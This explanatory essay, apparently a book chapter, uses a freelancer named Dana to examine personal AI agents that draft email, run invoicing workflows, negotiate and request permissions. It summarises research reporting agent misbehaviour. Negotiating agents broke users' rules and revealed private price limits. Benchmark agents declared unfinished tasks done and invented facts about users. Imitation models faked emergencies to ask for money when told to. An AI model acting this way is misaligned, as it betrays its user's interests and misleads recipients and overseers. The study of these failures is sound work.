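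Gmail now drafts whole emails from a person's own records. In January 2026, Google renamed its short replies Suggested Replies and made them better at matching the user's tone, according to Fortune (2026). Blake Barnes, who runs Gmail, told the magazine that the system learns a user's usual greetings and sign-offs from past emails, and what is going on in their life. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced in May that the drafting tool could match the style of earlier emails and insert relevant facts from Gmail and Google Drive. These additions help with content and tone, but the user still has to check drafts for promises they wouldn't make.

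Fortune reported that, according to Google's internal data, 70% of business users of the drafting tool took its suggestion. The figure doesn't measure how much they edited it first. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins note in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* that Microsoft also builds a writing assistant into its mail service, and that Facebook and X have their own.

Some agents, such as Meta's Muse, can also send the message. CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?* reports, citing the consulting firm Korn Ferry, that some companies use agents to handle basic correspondence and schedule meetings while employees are on holiday. An employee who is away may not see an agent's mistake for a week.

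### Imitating an ordinary person's style

Language models have read a great deal by and about famous writers, but almost nothing by someone like Dana. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on 400 ordinary authors, including 150 people from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and then wrote that text afresh. Trained classifiers judged whether the result and the original had the same author. These are the shares of GPT-4o's texts that passed:

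| Type of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Forum posts | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Blogs | 19.4% | 8.2% |

Most of the high score for emails can't be due to imitation, because GPT-4o reached 85% without seeing any of the person's writing. The classifiers compared each text with the original, and the model had seen a summary of that original, so the shared content probably raised the score.

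A second test shows more clearly that samples help. A classifier choosing each email's author from all 150 people put the right person in its top five for 60% of the emails GPT-4o wrote with samples and 29% of those it wrote without. A commercial AI detector classed only 17% of GPT-4o's emails as human, even when they were written with samples.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. The emails were much less recognisable when the samples were on the same subject, and the top-five rate fell from 69% to 36% in a follow-up with three models. Wang and colleagues suspect that such samples are too alike to show the range of a person's style. An agent that looks up only Dana's old replies to complaints might therefore sound less like her than one that reads a random selection.

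Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, made sure that the subject couldn't give the author away. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed each of six models three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. Another model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its style. For two such lists, *a* and *b*, the distance is:

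distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In a larger pool of reviewers, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if its distance from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Gupta and Ishihara had selected only reviewers whose own reviews were all this close to each other.

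Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never passed. Copying probably explains much of Gemini's lead. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, and 690 even when it was instructed not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences from one half of their own reviews in the other half. The models tested were those available in January 2026, so current ones may do better.

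It is dangerous for an email agent to reuse sentences from a person's past messages. If Dana once wrote "I'll take 10% off" to a client she liked, the agent could send Miller the same offer.

Training a model on someone's messages can work better than showing it samples. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or an AI imitation of that person, then guessed which it was.

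| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a sample chat and a memory of the person's past | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same | 25% |
| Small Llama model trained on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Small Llama model trained on the full message history, without memory | 42% |
| The same, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Replies from the models that worked from a sample chat were often too enthusiastic, which revealed that the person hadn't written them. The trained models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Training cost less than $5 in computing. The results support using an adapter to match Dana's style, but not to decide what she agrees to. Every model in the study would invent an emergency and ask for money in the person's name when instructed to.

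These participants knew they might be talking to a machine and were looking for signs of one. Miller hasn't been told that he might be, and a two-line email contains little evidence of who wrote it.

### What people let through

Dana could catch both a false tone and a false promise by reading each draft before it goes out, but people often approve drafts with few changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Each then received an AI-written paragraph based on their views and was asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

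Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. On scales from 0 to 100, these readers rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme when AI had helped. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about this effect didn't change how often people edited or which version they preferred.

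The writers may have thought the trade worthwhile, since about half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better. They also risked nothing, whereas Dana loses money if she overlooks a discount. But a similar shift in confidence could still hurt her, for example if the AI changed "I hope to fix this by Friday" to "This will be fixed by Friday".

People also misjudge whether an edited draft sounds like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (*Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the person's own. Participants still felt that these texts represented their style just as well as texts they had written alone. The AI had no samples of their writing, so drafts personalised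 with such samples might need less editing.

An agent that learns from approved drafts learns partly from its own writing. If Dana approves ten drafts that contain the same slightly stiff phrase, the agent may conclude that she likes it. It should keep a separate store of the emails she wrote unaided and use those as its evidence of her style.

### Executives' AI doubles

Some executives let a model answer in their name without reading the replies. Jeremy Allaire's AI double at Circle began as a writing assistant. Allaire was impressed by how well it captured his thinking, and his employees can now consult it before bringing something to him, according to The Straits Times.

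Allaire says the double takes part in discussions, and matters that need him still go to him. Other doubles in the same article give advice or present material. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's double has about 100 conversations a day, many with people who would otherwise ask him for advice. The analyst Greg Buzek charges $30 a month for access to his. At the storage company Wasabi, a video avatar of the chief marketing officer presented at a board meeting he couldn't attend. None of these tasks involves approving a budget or hiring someone.

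People can still mistake a double's advice for a decision. Suppose a Circle employee describes a plan and Allaire's double replies that it likes the idea. The reply is a prediction of Allaire's opinion, but the employee may treat it as his approval and spend a month on the work. A double should say whether it is repeating something the person has said or guessing, and should refer any request for permission to the person.

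A double can also fail because people want more than information. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his double but found that "they actually want to meet me."

### How recipients react

Recipients rarely suspect that AI wrote a message. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar studied this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which Molnar describes in The Conversation. They showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. Participants who believed that AI had written a message called the sender lazy or insincere. Those told nothing about its origin judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a human had written it. People who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious.

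Looking for signs of AI doesn't help much either. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged whether AI had altered LinkedIn-style posts. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without labels disclosing it, AI editing had no measurable effect on trust overall. But participants rated posts higher for trust and transparency when the prompt used to edit them was more detailed. The prompt that raised ratings most told the model to fit the post to LinkedIn and add an idea the writer hadn't supplied. The study used only six original posts, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, Miller can't be expected to notice that the agent invented a promise, and the promise may make the email more convincing.

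How much disclosing AI use lowers trust in the sender can depend on what the AI did. Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or social media post and told them who had written it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the email's sender was 5.53 if the sender had written it alone, 5.38 if AI had helped and 4.11 if AI had written it without oversight. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant.

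People consider it important to disclose AI use but penalise those who do, which the researchers call a disclosure paradox. In work email, the penalty applies mainly to messages that AI wrote alone. Dana would probably lose little by telling Miller that AI had helped with her wording, but much more by telling him that she had never read the email.

Other experiments found that disclosing even limited help from AI lowers trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments by Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke with more than 5,000 people. Trust fell in every experiment, and milder wording, such as a note that a person had reviewed the text, didn't prevent it. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. These experiments covered many kinds of work, and people may expect more originality from a designer's work than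 from a routine email. The email experiment had only about 90 people in each group, so it could also have missed a small loss of trust.

The type of message matters too. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send a certain message, on a scale from 1 to 9. From these ratings they calculated how strongly the message pointed to a warm sender:

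score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a score of 0.8, while a score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. A label saying that AI had helped moved the scores for apologies and messages of blame closer to 0.5. In a second experiment, the label made people who apologised or gave thanks seem less warm, but not people who boasted or blamed someone. A label would therefore weaken Dana's apology to Miller, but it might not weaken a stern reminder about an unpaid invoice.

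The best argument for disclosure is that it lets Miller judge how much attention Dana gave his complaint. Keeping quiet protects her reputation only as long as he assumes she wrote the email, and it is risky because Reimann and Schilke found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI. One argument against disclosure is that a label such as "written with AI" covers both a corrected comma and an email Dana never saw, so readers may punish her for ignoring an email when she only used AI to correct a comma. A more exact label, such as "Dana's assistant sent this automatically", would give Miller the fact he needs, and Dana could leave it off messages she has read and approved.

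Disclosure laws also mainly concern automatic messages. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty, which fits an agent that answers Miller by itself much better than a draft that Dana reads and sends. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale or influence their vote. That law covers accounts that run almost entirely without a person, so it doesn't clearly apply to a mailbox that Dana shares with her agent.

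### From drafting to sending

Dana can give the agent more freedom in stages, provided that it first passes a test for each one.

| Stage | What the agent does | What Dana should see first |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes replies that she edits and sends | Test drafts with correct facts and no invented commitments |
| Send after approval | Chooses which emails to answer and sends each reply once she approves it | Choices that match hers, a list of commitments with every draft, and proof that she notices bad ones |
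| Send alone | Sends certain kinds of message without asking | A long run of correct messages of that kind, and reliable handling of exceptions |

People readily accept AI text, so the number of drafts Dana approves unchanged is a poor test of the agent. A better test is for her to write her own replies to a sample of emails before she sees the agent's. To measure how well she checks drafts, the agent can also occasionally show her one with a deliberate mistake, such as an unwanted discount, and block it from being sent. If one draft in 20 contains a wrong commitment and she catches four out of five of these, one message in 100 will still go out wrong.

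Which messages the agent may send without asking Dana should depend on what they commit her to, not on who receives them. Confirming that a file has arrived commits her to almost nothing. But if Miller attaches a file and also asks for a discount, the agent should pass the email to her. The test has to include mixed emails like this, because an agent tested only on simple emails can score perfectly without recognising an exception.

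How long the run of correct messages must be depends on the cost of a mistake. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e*, Dana needs *n* correct messages in a row, where:

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If a wrong confirmation takes ten minutes of her time and a question takes one, sending without asking is worthwhile when the agent is wrong less than one time in ten. Establishing that the agent meets this threshold takes 29 correct messages, or about six weeks of mail if she confirms five files a week.

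A wrong answer about a price could cost Dana as much as a wrong invoice, whether or not the promise binds her. She would then need the same run of about 180 correct cases, which would take 15 years at one such question a month. These are probably also among the emails she most wants help with, since Lai and colleagues found that people prefer AI drafts for replies that take effort. The agent can keep drafting them, but Dana should approve each one.

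## Running workflows across a person's applications

On the last working day of the month, Dana asks her agent to "do the invoices". This is a workflow, a chain of steps across several applications in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. For each of her ten clients, the agent has to make six choices that depend on how Dana runs her business.

| Step | Application | Dana's choice |
|---|---|---|
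| Collect the month's hours | Time tracker | Which hours to bill, since she repairs small faults for free |
| Look for open complaints | Email | Whether to hold the invoice back |
| Describe the work | Accounting program | How much detail this client wants |
| Set the due date | Accounting program | Which clients get more time to pay |
| Send the invoice | Email | What to write in the covering note |
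| Follow up | Calendar and bank account | When to remind a client who hasn't paid |

### How errors add up

Suppose the agent makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake on one choice doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The chance that it gets all six right is:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Nearly five of Dana's ten invoices would then contain at least one mistake. For 95% of her invoices to be free of mistakes, the agent would need to get each choice right 99.1% of the time.

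In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands Miller's complaint may wrongly send his invoice, write the wrong note and remind him too early. When mistakes cluster like this, more of the other invoices are correct. If all the mistakes fell on the same invoices, 90% of invoices would have none.

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and shows the user its work before continuing. Dana most needs one just before the invoices go out, because she can't unsend them. If she catches four out of five mistakes there, each choice ends up right 98% of the time, and all six are right 89% of the time. An earlier checkpoint, such as one after the agent chooses the hours, would add little because the agent can easily redo a draft. She also needs one before the reminders go out weeks later, because a client may have paid or complained by then.

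The checkpoint should list the agent's choices as well as the finished invoices. An invoice for 12 hours doesn't show that the agent left out three more hours because it counted them as free repairs. Listing only the choices that differ from last month's would let Dana check ten invoices in a few minutes.

### One person's data in 17 applications

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) measured how well agents handle workflows that span several applications. It used a simulated computer with 17 web applications modelled on services such as Gmail, Airbnb and Chase, filled with the records of one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. For example, his bank account, calendar, email and chats contain matching records of a trip to Philadelphia. The 184 tasks came from requests by users of the agent OpenClaw. A language model checked each result against a list of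 requirements, with an average of 6.5 per task.

| Model | Average score for requirements met | Tasks fully solved | Fully solved with seven or more applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

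Opus solved 66% of the tasks that involved a single application, so its success rate fell by almost half on the longest chains, though those tasks may also have been harder in other ways. If Opus had met each requirement independently with a probability of 81.8%, it would have fully solved about 27% of tasks with 6.5 requirements. It solved twice as many because its mistakes clustered in the same tasks, so the 53% calculated for Dana is probably too low for an agent that is right 90% of the time.

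The researchers sorted the failed requirements into five types. In 354 cases the agent declared the task finished too early, and in 323 it skipped an application it needed. It gave up after an error on the screen in 129 cases, produced an incomplete document in 47 and made up facts about the user in 31. None of these types covers choices the user wouldn't have wanted, so the counts don't measure how often the agent made them.

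Eleven tasks did require the agent to work out a habit, such as how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries. Opus solved 82% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 45%. The paper's conclusion lists these tasks among the hardest, but Opus did much better on them than on the benchmark as a whole. But an agent asked about tipping knows which habit to look for, whereas when Dana asks for "the invoices", it has to notice for itself that her habits with late payers matter.

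### A missing preference or a failed click

An agent can set the wrong due date because it lacks the information that Dana gives a certain client more time, or because it has that information but fails to operate the date field. More evidence about Dana would help only in the first case. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are designed to separate these causes.

Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, gave agents 480 tasks on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. A request might ask how long a journey takes without saying that the user always cycles. The agent had to infer this from recordings of the same user's earlier tasks. These are the results for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro:

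| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7.7% |
| Recordings of the user's past tasks | 15.6% |
| A full list of the user's preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference the task required | 82.9% |

Judging by the last row, about 17% of tasks probably fail because of trouble with the websites themselves. Success fell by another 15 points when the agent had to pick the relevant preference from a list, so giving an agent a long profile may lead to more failures. But most of the loss came from having to infer preferences from past behaviour.

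A search found a relevant recording for 72% of tasks, but Gemini followed the right preference in only 28%. Some preferences were hard to find because adding a product to a wish list looks much like adding it to a shopping cart. Others were easy to find but hard to interpret, and agents often sorted products by price or name when the user usually filtered them.

Even when Gemini followed the right preference, it completed only 47% of tasks. Most of these failures involved not stopping at the right time, repeating the same steps or failing to operate a control. Gemini's success rate fell from 22.9% on tasks that depended on one preference to 8.3% on tasks that depended on two.

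The 15.6% score probably understates what a good user model could do. Every agent relied on a small model, GPT-5-nano, to interpret the recordings, and each user's history contained only one recording per preference. People who watched such recordings identified the preference 86% of the time. The recordings helped because they came from the right person. When the researchers replaced them with recordings from a user with opposite preferences, Gemini's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no recordings. In the coding experiment with skill files, by contrast, a stranger's file worked as well as the developer's own.

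*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a user whom the agent could ask questions. It tested seven models on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 applications, and gave each model a written log of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner had done. If the owner asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", the model can find the restaurant in the log, but only the owner knows how many people are coming.

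The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the personal choices right, and it fully completed 47.7% of tasks. It was right on 76% of the choices it could infer from the log and 51% of those it needed to ask about. It asked for fewer than half of the details that only the user could supply.

The researchers examined all 79 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 failed and found at least one mistake about the user's wishes in 89% of them. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Other times it didn't treat the detail as a choice, as when it booked a return flight on the dates the app had already filled in. Dana's accounting program may likewise fill in 30 days for payment, and an agent could leave that unchanged for a client who always gets 60.

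Telling Sonnet to look for gaps and ask about them before starting raised its success rate from 39% to 54%. It then asked for 85% of the details it needed from the user, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. Another model, Qwen 3.8-27B, did better when it saw the 50 most relevant events from the history, but did not improve further with the full log. It also asked for fewer of the details it needed than it had with no history.

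The log was tidier than a real person's records would be, because reviewers changed the data to make a habit clear wherever the evidence for it was weak or mixed. Models did worse on the few tasks in which the user's habits had recently changed or the request went against those habits. An agent working from Dana's actual records would regularly face both problems.

### Learning a procedure by watching

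Dana could also show the agent how she does the invoices. Businesses have long used robotic process automation, in which a program repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) points out that such programs break when the interface changes and don't work on unfamiliar ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 newer agents and found growing use of behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded actions.

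A recording can also become a skill file like those that coding agents use. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes one way to produce it:

1. A recorder captures the screen, mouse and keyboard while a person does the task. Where possible, it also captures the names of the buttons and fields they use.
2. A language model reads the list of actions and looks up images or stretches of video wherever an action is unclear.
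3. It writes instructions that replace the details of that occasion with general descriptions. "Enter 12 hours" becomes "enter the billable hours since the last invoice".
4. It keeps the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks that show whether the task is complete.

The researchers tested this on 64 of the MyPCBench tasks, then changed details such as a flight's destination and date and reused the same files.

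| Model | Original tasks, no file | Original tasks, with file | Changed tasks, no file | Changed tasks, with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

With a file, the models did about as well on the changed tasks as on the originals, which suggests that the files captured the procedure and not just the answers. The changed tasks used the same applications, so the test doesn't show how the models would do if Dana switched to a new accounting program. Without the keyboard log, which could contain her passwords, GPT-5.5's success rate on the original tasks fell by 22 points.

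OpenAI and Anthropic now offer features that turn a recording into a skill, so Dana could try this herself. But the researchers discarded any demonstration that ended in the wrong result, and nobody would check hers. Suppose her time tracker records only work at the computer, and she forgets to add her phone calls with clients. Following the skill file, the agent will bill only the hours in the tracker every month, and none of her ten clients will be charged for their calls.

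The automatic checks in *Work2Skill* cover the file's format and whether the model inspected its evidence, but not whether the instructions are correct. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), which replays recorded steps more literally, has a person or an agent review each recording. The reviewer can improve the descriptions and mark which text may change, but the recorded actions stay the same, so a mistaken click would remain.

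An agent can also mistake a single event for a rule. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, a man gets heartburn after a Thai curry, and his agent then assumes that Thai food always causes it. If Dana records her invoice run in a month when she gives Miller an extra fortnight because he is ill, an agent following that file may give him the extra fortnight every time.

Comparing several months would help expose such exceptions. In *PREDICT* (2024), a method tested on simulated users, an agent attempts a task, then infers the user's preferences by comparing its attempt with the user's own version. Dana's agent could prepare the invoices while she does them herself, then ask about each difference. This would reveal the extra fortnight but not the missing phone calls, because both versions would leave them out. To find the calls, the agent would have to compare the invoices with her calendar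 or call history.

### Buying and bargaining

Some workflows involve another party who wants something different. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent then had a budget of $100 and haggled with the others on Slack for a week without consulting the employee it represented.

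The company ran four versions of the market at once, but employees exchanged real goods based on only one. In that version, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees didn't learn about this difference until the end.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave those instructions.

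Employees showed little sign of noticing the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that some people noticed. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike normally can't know that another agent would have sold it for $65.

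One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had predicted his taste very well but didn't know he had that snowboard, which it could have learned by asking him.

A more capable model doesn't always get more for its user. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models tended towards balanced deals. When the retail price rose, leaving more profit to divide, two smaller OpenAI models took a larger share for the buyer, while GPT-5.2's share stayed fairly stable.

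An agent can also cost its user money by revealing what it knows about them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. The simulated user set the worst terms the agent could accept, named some facts as private and required approval for certain steps. In 48% of the agreements, the agent broke at least one of these rules.

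Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One agent told an internet provider that its client wouldn't accept less than $145 and got exactly $145. A simple rule-based agent usually obtained 70% of the possible gain above the user's limit, but none after Liu added one sentence stating the limit. The simulated opponents always exploited a revealed limit, but real ones may not, and the test didn't include the strongest commercial models. Still, if Dana's user model contains the lowest rate she would accept from Miller, her agent could reveal it.

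Limits can also change during a negotiation. When the simulated user raised their demands partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterward met the old limit but not the new one. Dana's agent should therefore recheck her instructions just before accepting an offer.

### Evidence from businesses

Project Deal involved real goods, but the participants were volunteers at Anthropic, which makes the agents, and little money was at stake. Anthropic had earlier let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the stock and set the prices at a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into giving them discounts.

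*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on a longer job, running a simulated business for a year. In price negotiations, accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50, and perfect bargaining would score 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest with 0.60. The models reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers, but they never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened during the year. The bargaining score leaves out these abandoned negotiations, although a forgotten order could cost a real business more than a poor price.

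Neither the office shop nor the simulation shows whether an ordinary firm would benefit from having an agent handle its invoicing. Researchers could test this by assigning some of a firm's clients to the agent and others to its staff, then comparing errors, late payments, lost clients and the time staff spend on corrections.

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for such agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. If an agent saves Dana half an hour on a $20 purchase, she may not mind paying $2.45 more than a better agent would have paid. But the same 12% difference on a year of Miller's fees could cost her far more than the time she saved was worth.

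## Setting what the agent may do and who answers for it

Dana's agent is 99% sure that she would sign a year-long contract from a new client and accept another client's invitation to a half-hour call. The agent may accept the invitation if Dana has put it in charge of her calendar, but it should leave the decision about the contract to her.

The contract's higher stakes only partly explain this. Suppose an unwanted contract would take up 40 hours of her time, and reading it properly would take half an hour. A 1% chance of losing 40 hours is an expected loss of 24 minutes, which is less than the reading time, so an agent following the rule that weighs the burden of a question against the harm of an error would sign. Although that rule can show whether an action is worth the risk, it can't show whether the agent has the authority to take it.

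Predicting that Dana would agree to a contract is different from her agreeing to it. Until she signs, she can refuse, ask for other terms or change her mind for no reason, and the client has no claim on her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and a contract that Dana would have signed is hypothetical in this sense.

She had already authorised the agent to accept the invitation when she told it to accept clients' calls during working hours. This is a standing permission, an approval given in advance for a class of actions. The forecast only helps the agent choose among the invitations it covers. Without the permission, accepting the call would also be unauthorised, though she would probably forgive it.

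### Writing the grant

A grant of authority puts such permissions in writing. Dana's might look like this:

| Part | What Dana writes |
|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Repair code in my own projects, draft invoices and replies, confirm that files have arrived, accept calls from clients |
| Data | Client mail, project folders, time tracker and invoices, but no bank statements or family messages |
| Spending | Up to $50 per purchase and $100 a month, counting discounts and refunds |
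| Recipients | Clients in the accounting program, at the addresses stored there |
| Duration | Until 31 March, unless I withdraw it sooner |
| Always ask first | Sending an invoice, signing anything, changing a price, deleting anything without a backup |

The grant lists what the agent may do, and the agent must ask before doing anything else, because Dana can't foresee every harmful action. The monthly limit prevents a string of $50 purchases. Discounts count as spending because 10% off a large bill can cost her more than anything the agent might buy. The rule about stored addresses protects her if a stranger writes in Miller's name and asks for copies of his invoices.

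The user model can help the agent interpret an unclear rule about what it may do, for example by judging whether correcting the tax on an invoice counts as changing a price. But neither the model nor an email from a client, however confidently worded, should add rules.

Written limits help, since the agents in *AM-Bench* almost always kept to them. Limits work even better when the agent can't break them, so Dana could give it a payment card capped at $100 a month. Bonatti and colleagues propose something similar for personal data, where software would automatically apply the user's policies, written in ODRL, a standard language for stating who may use what and under which conditions. They haven't tested the idea, and they point out that people tend to prefer broad policies because detailed ones are tiring, as when people accept all cookies. Dana is probably better off with a short list of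 limits that she keeps up to date than a long one she never rereads.

### A separate login for the agent

The easiest way to let an agent use the accounting program is to give it Dana's password. The blog Educated Guesswork describes how agents built into a web browser work similarly, acting as the user through the same links, buttons and form fields. A website therefore needs no special features to support them, but it has trouble telling an agent from the user.

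If Miller gets the same invoice twice, the program's log will list Dana as the sender of both, because the agent logs in with her password. Neither she nor the agent's developer can use the log to prove who sent the second one. The password also gives the agent access to everything Dana can open, so the limits in her grant hold only if the agent follows them. To shut the agent out, she has to change her own password.

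A separate credential avoids these problems. Many services use a standard called OAuth, in which the user approves a list of permissions and the service issues the agent a token, a key limited to those permissions. The service can record which token was used for each change, and Dana can cancel the agent's token without changing her own login. However, the available permissions are often less specific than the limits Dana has set. A mail service may let her allow or forbid sending but have no setting for "only to existing clients", so other software has to check the recipients.

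Hiding the password from the agent is useful, but it doesn't show the website whether the user or the agent clicked a button once the session has begun. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, handed control back to the user to enter login and payment details. Meta claims that its agent Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

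### Predicting permission

Even carefully set permissions don't cover every request an agent will need to make. An agent that books a flight may need a passport number, a card number and a home address, and if it asks about each one, it saves its user little work. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict users' answers instead.

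They had 203 Americans train an imaginary assistant. In each scenario, participants decided whether it could share certain data with a certain tool, such as a tax program. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". The predictor then worked in four steps:

1. A network linked people to the requests they had allowed or refused. From people with similar records, it estimated how each person would answer a new request.
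2. The system kept only the network's surest estimates, which covered 35% of requests.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received these estimates along with the person's own past decisions, age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
4. It answered "allow" or "deny" and gave a confidence score.

The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, using questions it hadn't been given before. The participants had allowed the request in 5,244 of these decisions, so a system that always predicted approval would have been right 69.3% of the time.

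| Method | Accuracy | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | All |
| Predictor without the person's past decisions | 66.9% | All |
| With decisions from one to four scenarios | 77.7% | All |
| With all available past decisions | 85.1% | All |
| The same, only when confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Without a history, the predictor did slightly worse than always answering yes. A record of the person's past decisions made it useful. Comparing the person with others added little, since the language model reached 84.4% from the person's own record alone.

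The system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people would refuse, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would allow. In 100 requests with the same mix, that is about five wrong grants and ten wrong refusals. A wrong refusal usually means the user has to answer a question, while a wrong grant gives data to a tool that may keep it, and the user may never find out. If the system decided only when it was confident, it would decide about 26 of the 100 requests, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74.

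At 94.4% accuracy, deciding without asking the user is worthwhile only if a mistake is less than about 18 times as bad as having to answer a question. That is surely true for sharing Dana's taste in music, but surely not for sharing Miller's bank details. The predictor was right every time on hobbies and interests but only 59.1% of the time on payment details, where most of its errors were refusals.

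The test also left out the most common answer, a request that the assistant ask again next time. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of requests, "never" for 11%, and this answer for the rest. Wu and colleagues excluded it because they wanted settled preferences to predict. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests on which people had made up their minds. In daily use, the system would also have to handle many requests for which the right prediction is that the person wants to be asked.

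### Can a prediction count as consent?

The best argument for predicted permission is that the permission people actually give is often misinformed or careless. When study participants wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Someone facing the twentieth request of the day may click "yes" without reading it. A good forecast could match what Dana would want on reflection better than that click does.

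There are also times when an agent can't ask its user first. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency on the assumption that the patient would agree. If Dana is on a plane and a client's server is about to delete her project files, her agent could reasonably save a copy on the same grounds.

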